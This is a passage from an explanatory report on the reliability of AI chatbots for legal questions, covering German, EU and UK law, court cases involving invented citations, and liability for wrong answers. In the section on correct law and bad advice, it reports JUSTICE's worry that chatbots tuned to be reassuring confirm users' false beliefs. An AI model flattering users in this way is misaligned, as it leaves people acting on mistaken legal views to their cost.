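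The evidence that models know less about smaller jurisdictions is stronger. They did far worse on the Saudi data-protection law than on the GDPR, and worse on Swiss law than on international law in the Zurich exams. In both comparisons, the questions or the laws differed in other ways too. A cleaner test would give a model the same facts several times, changing only the country, as with Ben's order, and check both the result and where the rule came from. Some versions should name no country, to see whether the model asks.

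### What a dated database can fix

A dated database stores every version of a provision with the dates it was in force. In Prior and colleagues' system, a program finds the date in the question and discards versions not in force then. The model identifies the relevant statute, and the system searches the remaining versions. When the researchers removed the date filter on some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Such a database solves the problem of the tenant's email because it contains the 2025 wording of § 574b, even if the model's training data does not. Unlike a web search, it would also exclude proposals and abandoned bills.

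Someone has to maintain a database of past versions of statutes. Germany has no official, machine-readable one, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website.

Models can still reason poorly about the law when they have the right text. With the dated database, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct result on 83% of the questions about recent amendments, but a model judge gave full marks for reasoning to 50% of its answers. On older cases that needed several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct result on 74% and reasoned correctly on 29%.

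The filter also needs the right date, which the test questions usually made easy to identify. Li's case has at least two dates, the guarantee in 2016 and the lawsuit in 2023, and a program that picked the later one would retrieve the wrong law. Huang and colleagues make the same point about filtering by date in general.

Searching by the correct date can still return the wrong version of a law if a transitional rule applies. Since 1 January 2025, for example, a German commercial lease for more than a year no longer needs handwritten signatures, but legislators kept the old requirement for another year for leases that already existed. A database search for the law of March 2025 would return the new wording, which did not yet apply to an unchanged lease from 2022. The developers would also have to store the transitional rules and link them to the provisions they affect.

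A database cannot show which country's law governs if the user has not given the facts that decide it. In Ben's case, the program would have to ask where the parties are based and whether the contract names a law, as a lawyer would before opening the civil code.

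## What happens when people act on the answers?

Researchers who test models usually grade only the answers. People with a legal problem act on those answers by sending a letter, cancelling a contract or letting a deadline pass, and how much this harms them depends on more than whether the model got the law right.

### Who asks, and for what

In a 2026 survey from Clio, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has some interest in finding that AI use is common. Davies (2026), a defence lawyer in Kansas, quotes these figures in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*.

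In the winter of 2025–26, the British law reform charity JUSTICE and a university research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among 55- to 64-year-olds. The respondents belonged to an online panel, so they were probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average person.

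Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. Many concerned matters that civil codes govern, such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits and disputes with neighbours. People asked what their rights were, and also asked for a complaint letter, a lawyer's email put into "normal person language", or a script for a phone call with a bailiff. Only 6% of the users had relied on the chatbot alone. Users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but the survey cannot show whether the chatbot replaced the solicitor or people without one turned to the chatbot.

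Lawyers use the same tools. The share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas (2026). Legal research was the most common purpose, and 63% of users worked with ChatGPT, compared with 30% for the leading specialised product. Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* draws on surveys of more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland. The Law Gazette reports that 89% of the professionals used AI, while 7% of clients remembered their lawyer telling them so. Some clients may have forgotten, and some lawyers may not have used AI on those clients' cases. Still, some clients may be relying on a chatbot through their lawyer without knowing it.

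### Whose advice would people follow?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, had ChatGPT-4o and three British lawyers answer the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in an online forum. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Those who did not know who had written the answers gave the model's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who did know gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 78 new participants who were not told the source also rated the model's answers higher, at 7.08 compared with 6.82.

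In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They did slightly better than guessing, with a score equivalent to picking the lawyer's text out of a pair 59% of the time.

The preference for the model was small, and people were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice. Their inability to judge the advice on its merits matters more. In one question, a council had rejected a person's planned metal fence and demanded plain timber. ChatGPT-4o cited planning legislation and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or colour only in special cases, such as a listed building or a conservation area. A reader who followed the model might have given up a fence that the law allowed.

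Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate. They found that the model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', at 124 words on average against 170, and harder to read, and they suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for quality. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the lawyers, who worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph. The model is also old, and the ratings show only what participants said they would do.

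*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) observed how people acted on chatbot advice, although the advice was about cybersecurity policy. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks by following a chatbot's incorrect advice. Four people completed their tasks despite rating their trust in the chatbot as very low. Another chatbot, which was supposed to give good advice, made an unplanned mistake, and the participants who received the wrong advice did not question it. If people treat legal advice in the same way, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" will not protect them much.

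### Correct law, bad advice

Davies describes a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot points to the right clause, but it has no information about her agreement by email to wait another week. The same thing can happen under the German Civil Code.

Mara runs a restaurant through a limited company and has ordered 40 chairs for delivery on 1 June. They don't arrive. On 10 June she asks a chatbot whether she can get out of the contract. It answers that under § 323(1) BGB she must give the supplier a reasonable period to deliver and may withdraw if the period passes without delivery. The answer summarizes the rule fairly. Mara gives the supplier a week, hears nothing, withdraws and buys chairs elsewhere.

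On 2 June, however, the supplier had asked for time until the end of the month, and Mara had agreed in a friendly email, which moved the delivery date. § 323(1) concerns a performance that is due, and a period that a buyer sets before the due date has no effect, so Mara's withdrawal has no effect either. When the chairs arrive on 30 June, her company has to pay for both sets. Mara didn't tell the chatbot about the email because she had no reason to think it mattered, and no question from the chatbot prompted her to mention it.

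An otherwise correct answer can also omit a deadline. If the chairs arrive on time but wobble, Mara might ask how long she has to complain. "Two years" is the period for defects in goods under § 438 BGB, and a private buyer could rely on it. But Mara's company is a merchant, and § 377 of the German Commercial Code requires a merchant who buys from another merchant to inspect the goods promptly and report defects without undue delay. If the company first mentions the wobble after two months, the law normally treats the chairs as approved and the company loses its claims. A program that searches only the BGB would miss this rule.

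The third trap is the choice of remedy. Mara reports the wobble at once, and the chatbot correctly tells her that the supplier is liable for defects. She has a carpenter fix the legs and sends the supplier the bill. She will normally have to pay it herself, because a buyer must first give the seller the chance to repair or replace the goods. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make a seller reimburse a buyer who had arranged a repair without giving the seller that chance.

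People can choose the wrong remedy under the GDPR too. A chatbot may correctly tell someone whose data a company has leaked that Article 77 lets her complain to a supervisory authority, but the authority cannot award her money. She has to claim compensation from the company under Article 82, if necessary in court, and in Germany the complaint does not stop the limitation period for that claim.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Davies notes that a person who asks how to get a criminal charge dismissed may learn little about the evidence a prosecutor could bring at trial. In one conversation that JUSTICE collected, a person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed. JUSTICE worries that training chatbots to be friendly and reassuring makes them more likely to confirm false beliefs. A lawyer has a professional reason to look for weak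 points in a client's story, but a chatbot may do so only when asked.

### Tests of tools on the market

The most quoted audit of professional tools appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. It found that legal research systems with retrieval gave false answers at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Davies describes the same result as incorrect or misleading answers from three specialised tools. Those rates are high for products that lawyers pay for, and they fit the finding in earlier sections that models can misread provisions even when the search has found them.

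The rate is also out of date. Varun Magesh and colleagues released the study in 2024, so the products they tested are at least two years old, yet Davies quoted the figure in December 2026 as if it described tools in general. The questions concerned American law, where the answer is often found in earlier judgments. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how a current product would handle the BGB or the GDPR.

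In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six free or widely available AI tools 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights, and its experts marked the answers. Perplexity scored highest with 71 out of 100, ChatGPT, the most popular tool, scored 64, and Meta AI scored lowest with 55. The scores cover all the topics and combine accuracy with clarity, usefulness and suitable warnings, so they don't show how often the legal answers were correct.

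ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews all missed that only some British broadband providers have signed the voluntary code that lets customers leave a slow contract without a penalty. Two of them told users that they could leave any contract. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. In each case the tool found a real rule but left out the condition that limits it. A broadband customer who cancels because of such an answer may have to pay an exit fee.

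Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. The consumer group Which? warns that this can lead to deadlock and may put the customer in breach of contract. The advice would have been better in Germany, where § 641(3) BGB allows a customer who can demand repairs to hold back a reasonable part of the price, usually twice the cost of the repair. Withholding the whole price over a small defect would still go too far.

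The Open University put six questions from its free law clinic to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard, and the first problem it listed was also where the law came from. Those tools have since been replaced, but the choice of questions is worth copying because they were typical of what the clinic's clients ask.

Chatbots can also send people to the wrong lawyer. The charity Blind Justice UK asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the top property solicitors in Doncaster, and the regulator had penalised the firm that all three listed first. Claude also recommended a firm in Maidenhead that the regulator had closed seven months earlier, according to *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026). The chatbots gave disciplinary information when the charity asked for it directly, so someone looking for a solicitor would have to know to ask.

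European law requires little such testing. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires a risk assessment for systems that help judges decide cases, but does not classify chatbots that answer citizens' legal questions as high-risk. The testing is largely left to consumer groups, charities and universities, whose tests are small and soon out of date.

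### Invented rulings in court

A fabricated citation may go unnoticed in a private chat, but in court the other side or the judge will often look it up. Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a judgment that does not exist.

The total was about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly numbers fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

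The fall may be partly due to decisions being found late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves about 940 from earlier years, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported, so Charlotin apparently found many older decisions later. Some decisions from the summer of 2026 are probably still missing too. A real fall is still plausible, since the leading models now rarely invent provisions. They can cite a real provision for a claim it doesn't support, but a court that rejects such an argument has no reason to mention AI, so the case never reaches the database.

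Europe's share is uncertain for a similar reason. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court records are easier to get.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases, which reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

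People can cite invented cases without opening a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer shown in an ordinary internet search.

In Germany, litigants can now lose the chance to appeal, whatever the merits of their case, because their lawyer cited rulings that AI invented. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Labour Court rejected as inadmissible a party's complaint against a refusal of permission to appeal. Only a qualified representative may file such a complaint, and according to Albrecht (2026), in *BAG*, the court held that a brief containing invented rulings does not meet this requirement. BRAK's *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten* reports that the Federal Court of Justice has warned that copying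 AI text into the grounds of an appeal could have the same result.

A mistake can also cost money directly. Schebitz (2026) reports in *KI-Schriftsatz* that Bavaria's constitutional court charged its maximum fee of €3,000 over an AI-written brief with invented judgments.

### Longer filings and free complaints

AI-written filings take up courts' time even when they contain no invented cases. In August 2026 the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned that a massive, AI-driven rise in urgent applications could block the courts (Rath, 2026, interview in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). Social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants there usually pay no court fees and need no lawyer in the first two instances, so filing an application written by a chatbot costs almost nothing.

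Judges elsewhere in Germany describe the same pressure. In Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026), the head of the judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt complains of filings hundreds of pages long and wants professional AI tools for judges. Lausitzer Rundschau's *Justiz in Brandenburg* (2026) describes people going to court with 800 pages of AI material. A long filing can hurt the person who submits it, because a judge may struggle to find the argument that would have succeeded.

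An American paper examined 1,600 federal court filings by people without lawyers and estimated that the share of AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that software for detecting AI text is unreliable and that the paper ignores other causes of lawsuits, such as the economy. The first objection casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the rise, because a detector with a steady error rate would not produce such a steep rise by itself. The second is stronger, because people who would have sued anyway may simply have started using AI to write their filings.

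Supervisory authorities are exposed to the same change because a complaint is free under Article 57(3), needs no lawyer, and must be looked into as far as appropriate. If the authority fails to tell the person about progress within three months, the person can go to court. Under Article 57(4), an authority may refuse a request or charge for it only if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a man who had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints in under two years. It held that a large number of complaints does not by itself make them excessive, and that the authority must also show that the person intended to abuse the system.

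An official who receives a 60-page complaint written by a chatbot has to read enough of it to find out whether it describes a real violation, which takes staff time away from other cases. But AI can also improve complaints. A person who would once have written "this shop keeps bothering me" may now give the date of an access request, cite Article 15 and explain that the one-month limit has passed, which is most of what the official needs. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many complaints are of each kind, because authorities do not normally publish the complaints they receive.

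### People without a lawyer

Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves. Judges and lawyers tend to see them as a burden, but many of these people would not have had a lawyer anyway. According to The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot* (2026), Americans who could not afford a lawyer for a civil dispute often had to drop their claims or manage alone, and some now use AI to pursue them. Georgetown Law accuses critics of blaming people for using the one resource they can afford.

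The accuracy a chatbot needs depends on what other help the user could get and what she risks by acting on the answer. A tenant claiming a €900 deposit may not reasonably be able to pay a lawyer for an hour's work. If a chatbot tells her that the landlord's successor owes her the money and drafts a polite letter, she risks little by sending it, even if it cites the wrong section. A tenant who uses the same chatbot to decide whether to ignore an eviction notice risks her home, so an error rate acceptable for the letter could be far too high for that decision.

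There is some evidence that AI helps people without full legal training produce better work. Participants in the German exam experiment described earlier did much better with AI, but most of them had studied law and the exam supplied all the facts.

The court databases can't be used to weigh the benefits against the harm, because they record only failures. If a landlord returns a deposit after receiving a letter drafted by a chatbot, there is no court decision to record. JUSTICE found that people were getting explanations and drafting help they evidently could not get elsewhere, mostly for problems that legal aid does not cover. It did not assess the quality of the chatbots' replies or learn how the disputes ended, and it plans follow-up interviews to find out what people did with the advice.

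Chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey were younger, more often male and more often employed than non-users. They drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as family, search engines and government websites, while non-users drew on 1.9. People with the most sources are also best placed to notice when a chatbot is wrong. JUSTICE fears that the gap in access to help may widen for people who are older, out of work or not online, who may have neither a lawyer nor a chatbot to ask.

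## Who bears the loss when an answer is wrong?

A letting agency in Bremen, a limited company with six employees, asks everyone who applies for a flat to send their pay slips. The owner asks a chatbot how long the agency may keep unsuccessful applicants' pay slips. The chatbot answers that it may keep them for ten years because tax law requires businesses to keep their records that long. That rule covers the agency's own accounts, but not these pay slips. Article 5(1)(e) GDPR lets the agency keep them only as long as it needs them, which is probably a few months, in case a rejected applicant claims discrimination.

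Two years later one of these applicants asks for a copy of her data, finds that the agency still has her pay slips, and complains. The supervisory authority discovers 900 such files and fines the company €8,000. The company's lawyer costs another €3,000.

### Why the authority fines the agency

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller. The agency decided to collect and keep the pay slips, so it is the controller. The chatbot's provider made neither decision and never handled the files, so the authority cannot fine the provider for keeping them.

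An organisation can remain responsible for a system that another firm builds for it. Lithuania's public health centre had a private company develop an app to monitor people exposed to COVID-19, and the data protection authority fined the centre €12,000. According to Ravia and Hammer, the centre argued that it was not the controller because it had neither processed the data itself nor signed an agreement with the developer. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument.

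The agency could also argue that it didn't know it was breaking the law. The closest real case is the CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), in which a housing company contested a fine of over €14 million. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* explains that the authority had fined the company for storing tenants' data longer than necessary. The Court held that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But PwC notes that a controller meets this condition if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) adds that a company answers for anyone acting on its behalf, so it can't escape a fine because an employee made the mistake.

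The agency would probably fail this test, because a short search would have found the guidance that Germany's data protection authorities publish for landlords on flat-seekers' data. In a 2013 competition case, the Court held that a company could not escape a fine by showing that it had followed a lawyer's mistaken advice, so a chatbot's answer is unlikely to excuse a company either.

Relying on the chatbot could still affect the amount of the fine. Under Article 83(2) GDPR, an authority must consider, among other things, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what the controller did to limit the harm, and how well it cooperated. The saved conversation shows that the owner tried to follow the law, so an intentional infringement is implausible. It also shows that she recognised the question but asked nobody else, although chatbots commonly warn that they make mistakes. An authority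 could treat the conversation as evidence of both good faith and carelessness. Deleting the 900 files immediately would probably help the agency more than the conversation would. For a minor infringement, the authority can issue a reprimand instead of a fine.

The applicants can also claim compensation under Article 82. The agency avoids liability only if it proves that it is not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, and the chatbot's answer does not prove that.

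### What the provider promised

The agency could try to recover the €11,000 from the chatbot's provider, but German law makes this hard. Under § 675(2) BGB, a person who gives advice does not have to compensate someone who follows it, unless a contract, a tort or another statute creates that responsibility.

The agency has a contract with the provider, but the provider may have promised very little in it. A provider of a general chatbot usually undertakes to keep a service running and warns users about the answers in its terms. In its 2024 European terms, for example, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. German courts treat paid online software largely as a rental, so the agency would have to show that the software was defective. The provider would reply that every chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, that it had told users this, and that one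 wrong answer is therefore not a defect. This reply would be much weaker if the provider had advertised a data-protection assistant with lawyer-checked answers. If the agency used a free version, a court might apply the rules for gratuitous contracts, under which the provider is liable only for intent and gross negligence.

Terms for business customers also often cap the provider's liability, commonly at the fees of the past year. If the agency pays €25 a month for each of its six employees, the cap is €1,800. German law restricts such clauses even between businesses. A provider that uses standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, and it must cover at least the typical, foreseeable loss if it breaches its essential duties. If a clause goes too far, courts strike it out entirely instead of trimming it to what the law allows.

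But the contract may choose another country's law. Several large AI companies serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, and if their business terms choose Irish law, the German restrictions would not normally protect the agency. Consumers keep the mandatory protection of their home country when a business directs its services there, even if the contract chooses another law.

The fine itself may be recoverable. The Federal Court of Justice has allowed clients to recover fines from tax advisers whose errors led to the fines. But § 254 BGB reduces a claim if the injured party was also careless. If a court found the provider liable and the agency equally at fault, the agency would recover €5,500.

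Without a contract claim, the agency would have to rely on tort law. § 823(1) BGB protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not money as such, so it does not cover a fine.

### Product liability and the directive that failed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, including software that a company supplies free of charge. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt implementing laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Chatbots released earlier remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial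 later change may make an old product count as a new one.

The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would not help the agency even if the chatbot had appeared in 2027, because only natural persons can claim under Article 5 and the agency is a company. An owner who ran the agency in her own name would meet that condition, but the directive would not cover her fine. Article 6 limits compensation to death and injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Recital 24 of the adopted text adds that pure economic loss, such as a fine, does not by itself trigger liability.

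Some people who follow wrong legal advice from a chatbot might have a claim under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she can ignore an eviction notice, she loses her home, and a doctor diagnoses depression. Article 6 covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and Article 15 would prevent the provider from using its terms of use to exclude liability. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court would have to presume one once she showed that it was likely.

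The provider would cite recital 13, under which information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. The tenant could reply that recital 13 counts software as a product, and that a chatbot is software that produced the harmful answer while running, whereas a newspaper prints a finished text. It is an open question which argument would win. Even if the tenant's does, she still has to show that the chatbot lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect.

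A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped claimants bring fault-based claims, chiefly by giving them access to evidence and making it easier to prove that an AI provider's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The withdrawal made little difference to the agency, because the proposal would have eased the proof of claims that national law already allowed, and § 823(1) BGB allows no claim for a fine.

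### May a chatbot give legal advice?

German rules on who may give legal advice provide another route to compensation. The Legal Services Act (Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz, or RDG) defines a legal service in § 2(1) as any activity in another person's specific matter that requires a legal examination of the individual case. § 3 allows such services only where a statute permits them, as it does for lawyers. Because the Act exists to protect people from unqualified advice, its ban probably counts as a protective law under § 823(2) BGB, which, unlike § 823(1), covers purely financial loss. If the chatbot's answer was an unlawful legal service, the agency might recover its loss without relying on the contract.

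The leading judgment, from 9 September 2021, concerns Smartlaw, a contract generator that a legal publisher sold online. Customers answered mostly multiple-choice questions, and the software assembled a contract from stored clauses. The Hamburg bar association sued, arguing that only lawyers may draft individual contracts for others. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a draft in this way is not a legal service (headnote in Betriebs-Berater, 2021). Koster (2021) describes the result as permission for publishers to run such generators.

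The Court compared the generator with a book of forms. The publisher had written the clauses in advance for typical situations, and the software ignored anything about the customer that the standard questions did not cover. The Court concluded that users would therefore not expect anyone to examine their own case. *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), a statement by the losing side, the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, points out that the publisher had promised an "individual" contract made in cooperation with a lawyer.

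This reasoning does not fit language models well. A language model has no fixed list of questions, its answer depends on whatever the user tells it, and it writes a new text for that situation. The agency's owner described her own files and wanted an answer about them. But a provider may not know that the question exists, and lawyers dispute whether software can carry out an "activity" within the meaning of § 2. A general chatbot is also not a product specifically for legal advice, while one marketed as a digital lawyer would be at much greater legal risk. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* notes that the judgment dealt specifically with a pre-programmed generator, so it does not settle the question for language models. No German court appears to have decided that question yet.

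Two German rulings of 2026 rejected the related defence that nobody is responsible for what a chatbot writes. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a cosmetic surgery company responsible for false statements its website's chatbot made about its managing directors' specialist qualifications. HÄRTING explains that the court treated the answers as the company's own conduct. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). On 28 May a Munich court held a search engine operator directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI-generated overviews. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content and denied the operator the protection that EU law gives to search engines and hosts (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026).

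The Hamm case was about misleading advertising and the Munich case was about harm to the companies that the overviews described, so neither concerned advice. The two cases make it harder for the agency's provider to deny responsibility for the ten-year answer, but the agency would still have to show that the provider had broken a legal duty.

Other countries restrict legal advice differently. In England anyone may give legal advice, and the law restricts only certain activities, such as conducting litigation. Japan's Attorney Act forbids non-attorneys from handling legal disputes for payment as a business, so a free chatbot is less likely to violate it.

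### High-risk in court, but not at the agency

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers the tools for judges already mentioned and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution. It does not list legal advice to the public or research tools for lawyers.

The rules for court tools do not apply until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

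Other parts of the AI Act also apply to chatbots that answer legal questions. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. As an organisation that uses AI at work, the agency must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4 in its 2026 wording, though it need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A short instruction not to act on a chatbot's legal answer without reading the provision would be a sensible start. None of these rules gives the agency a claim to compensation for a wrong answer.

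### If the agency had asked a lawyer

The agency would be in a much stronger position if a lawyer had told it to keep the pay slips for ten years. The authority could still fine the agency, but the lawyer was hired to give legal advice, so the wrong answer would itself be a breach of contract. German lawyers must carry professional insurance of at least €250,000 per claim, and the law limits how far they can reduce their liability by agreement. The client's claim would be the same if the lawyer had got the wrong answer from a chatbot.

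A lawyer also has a professional duty to check AI output. Remmertz (2026) derives this duty from § 43 of the Federal Lawyers' Act, which requires lawyers to practise conscientiously, in *Hinweise zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, the German Federal Bar's October 2026 guide. Lawyers must review the output themselves and make the final check, with particular care about invented content, which has already led some German litigants to lose their appeals. Lawyers have no general duty to use AI, but if they do, they must also keep clients' information confidential, so they cannot paste a client's file into just any chatbot.

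According to beck-aktuell's *Organisation in der Kanzlei* (2026), the bar's rule-making assembly wants § 31 of its professional rules (the Berufsordnung, or BORA) to include a duty to organise the use of AI within a firm. The change is not meant to create a new professional duty.

A lawyer checking the chatbot's answer to the agency would open § 147 of the Fiscal Code, which sets tax retention periods for a business's own books, letters and vouchers, and for other documents that matter for its taxes. An unsuccessful applicant's pay slips do not matter for the agency's taxes, so the lawyer would look for the rule that does govern them. That rule is in Article 5 GDPR, which the chatbot never mentioned.
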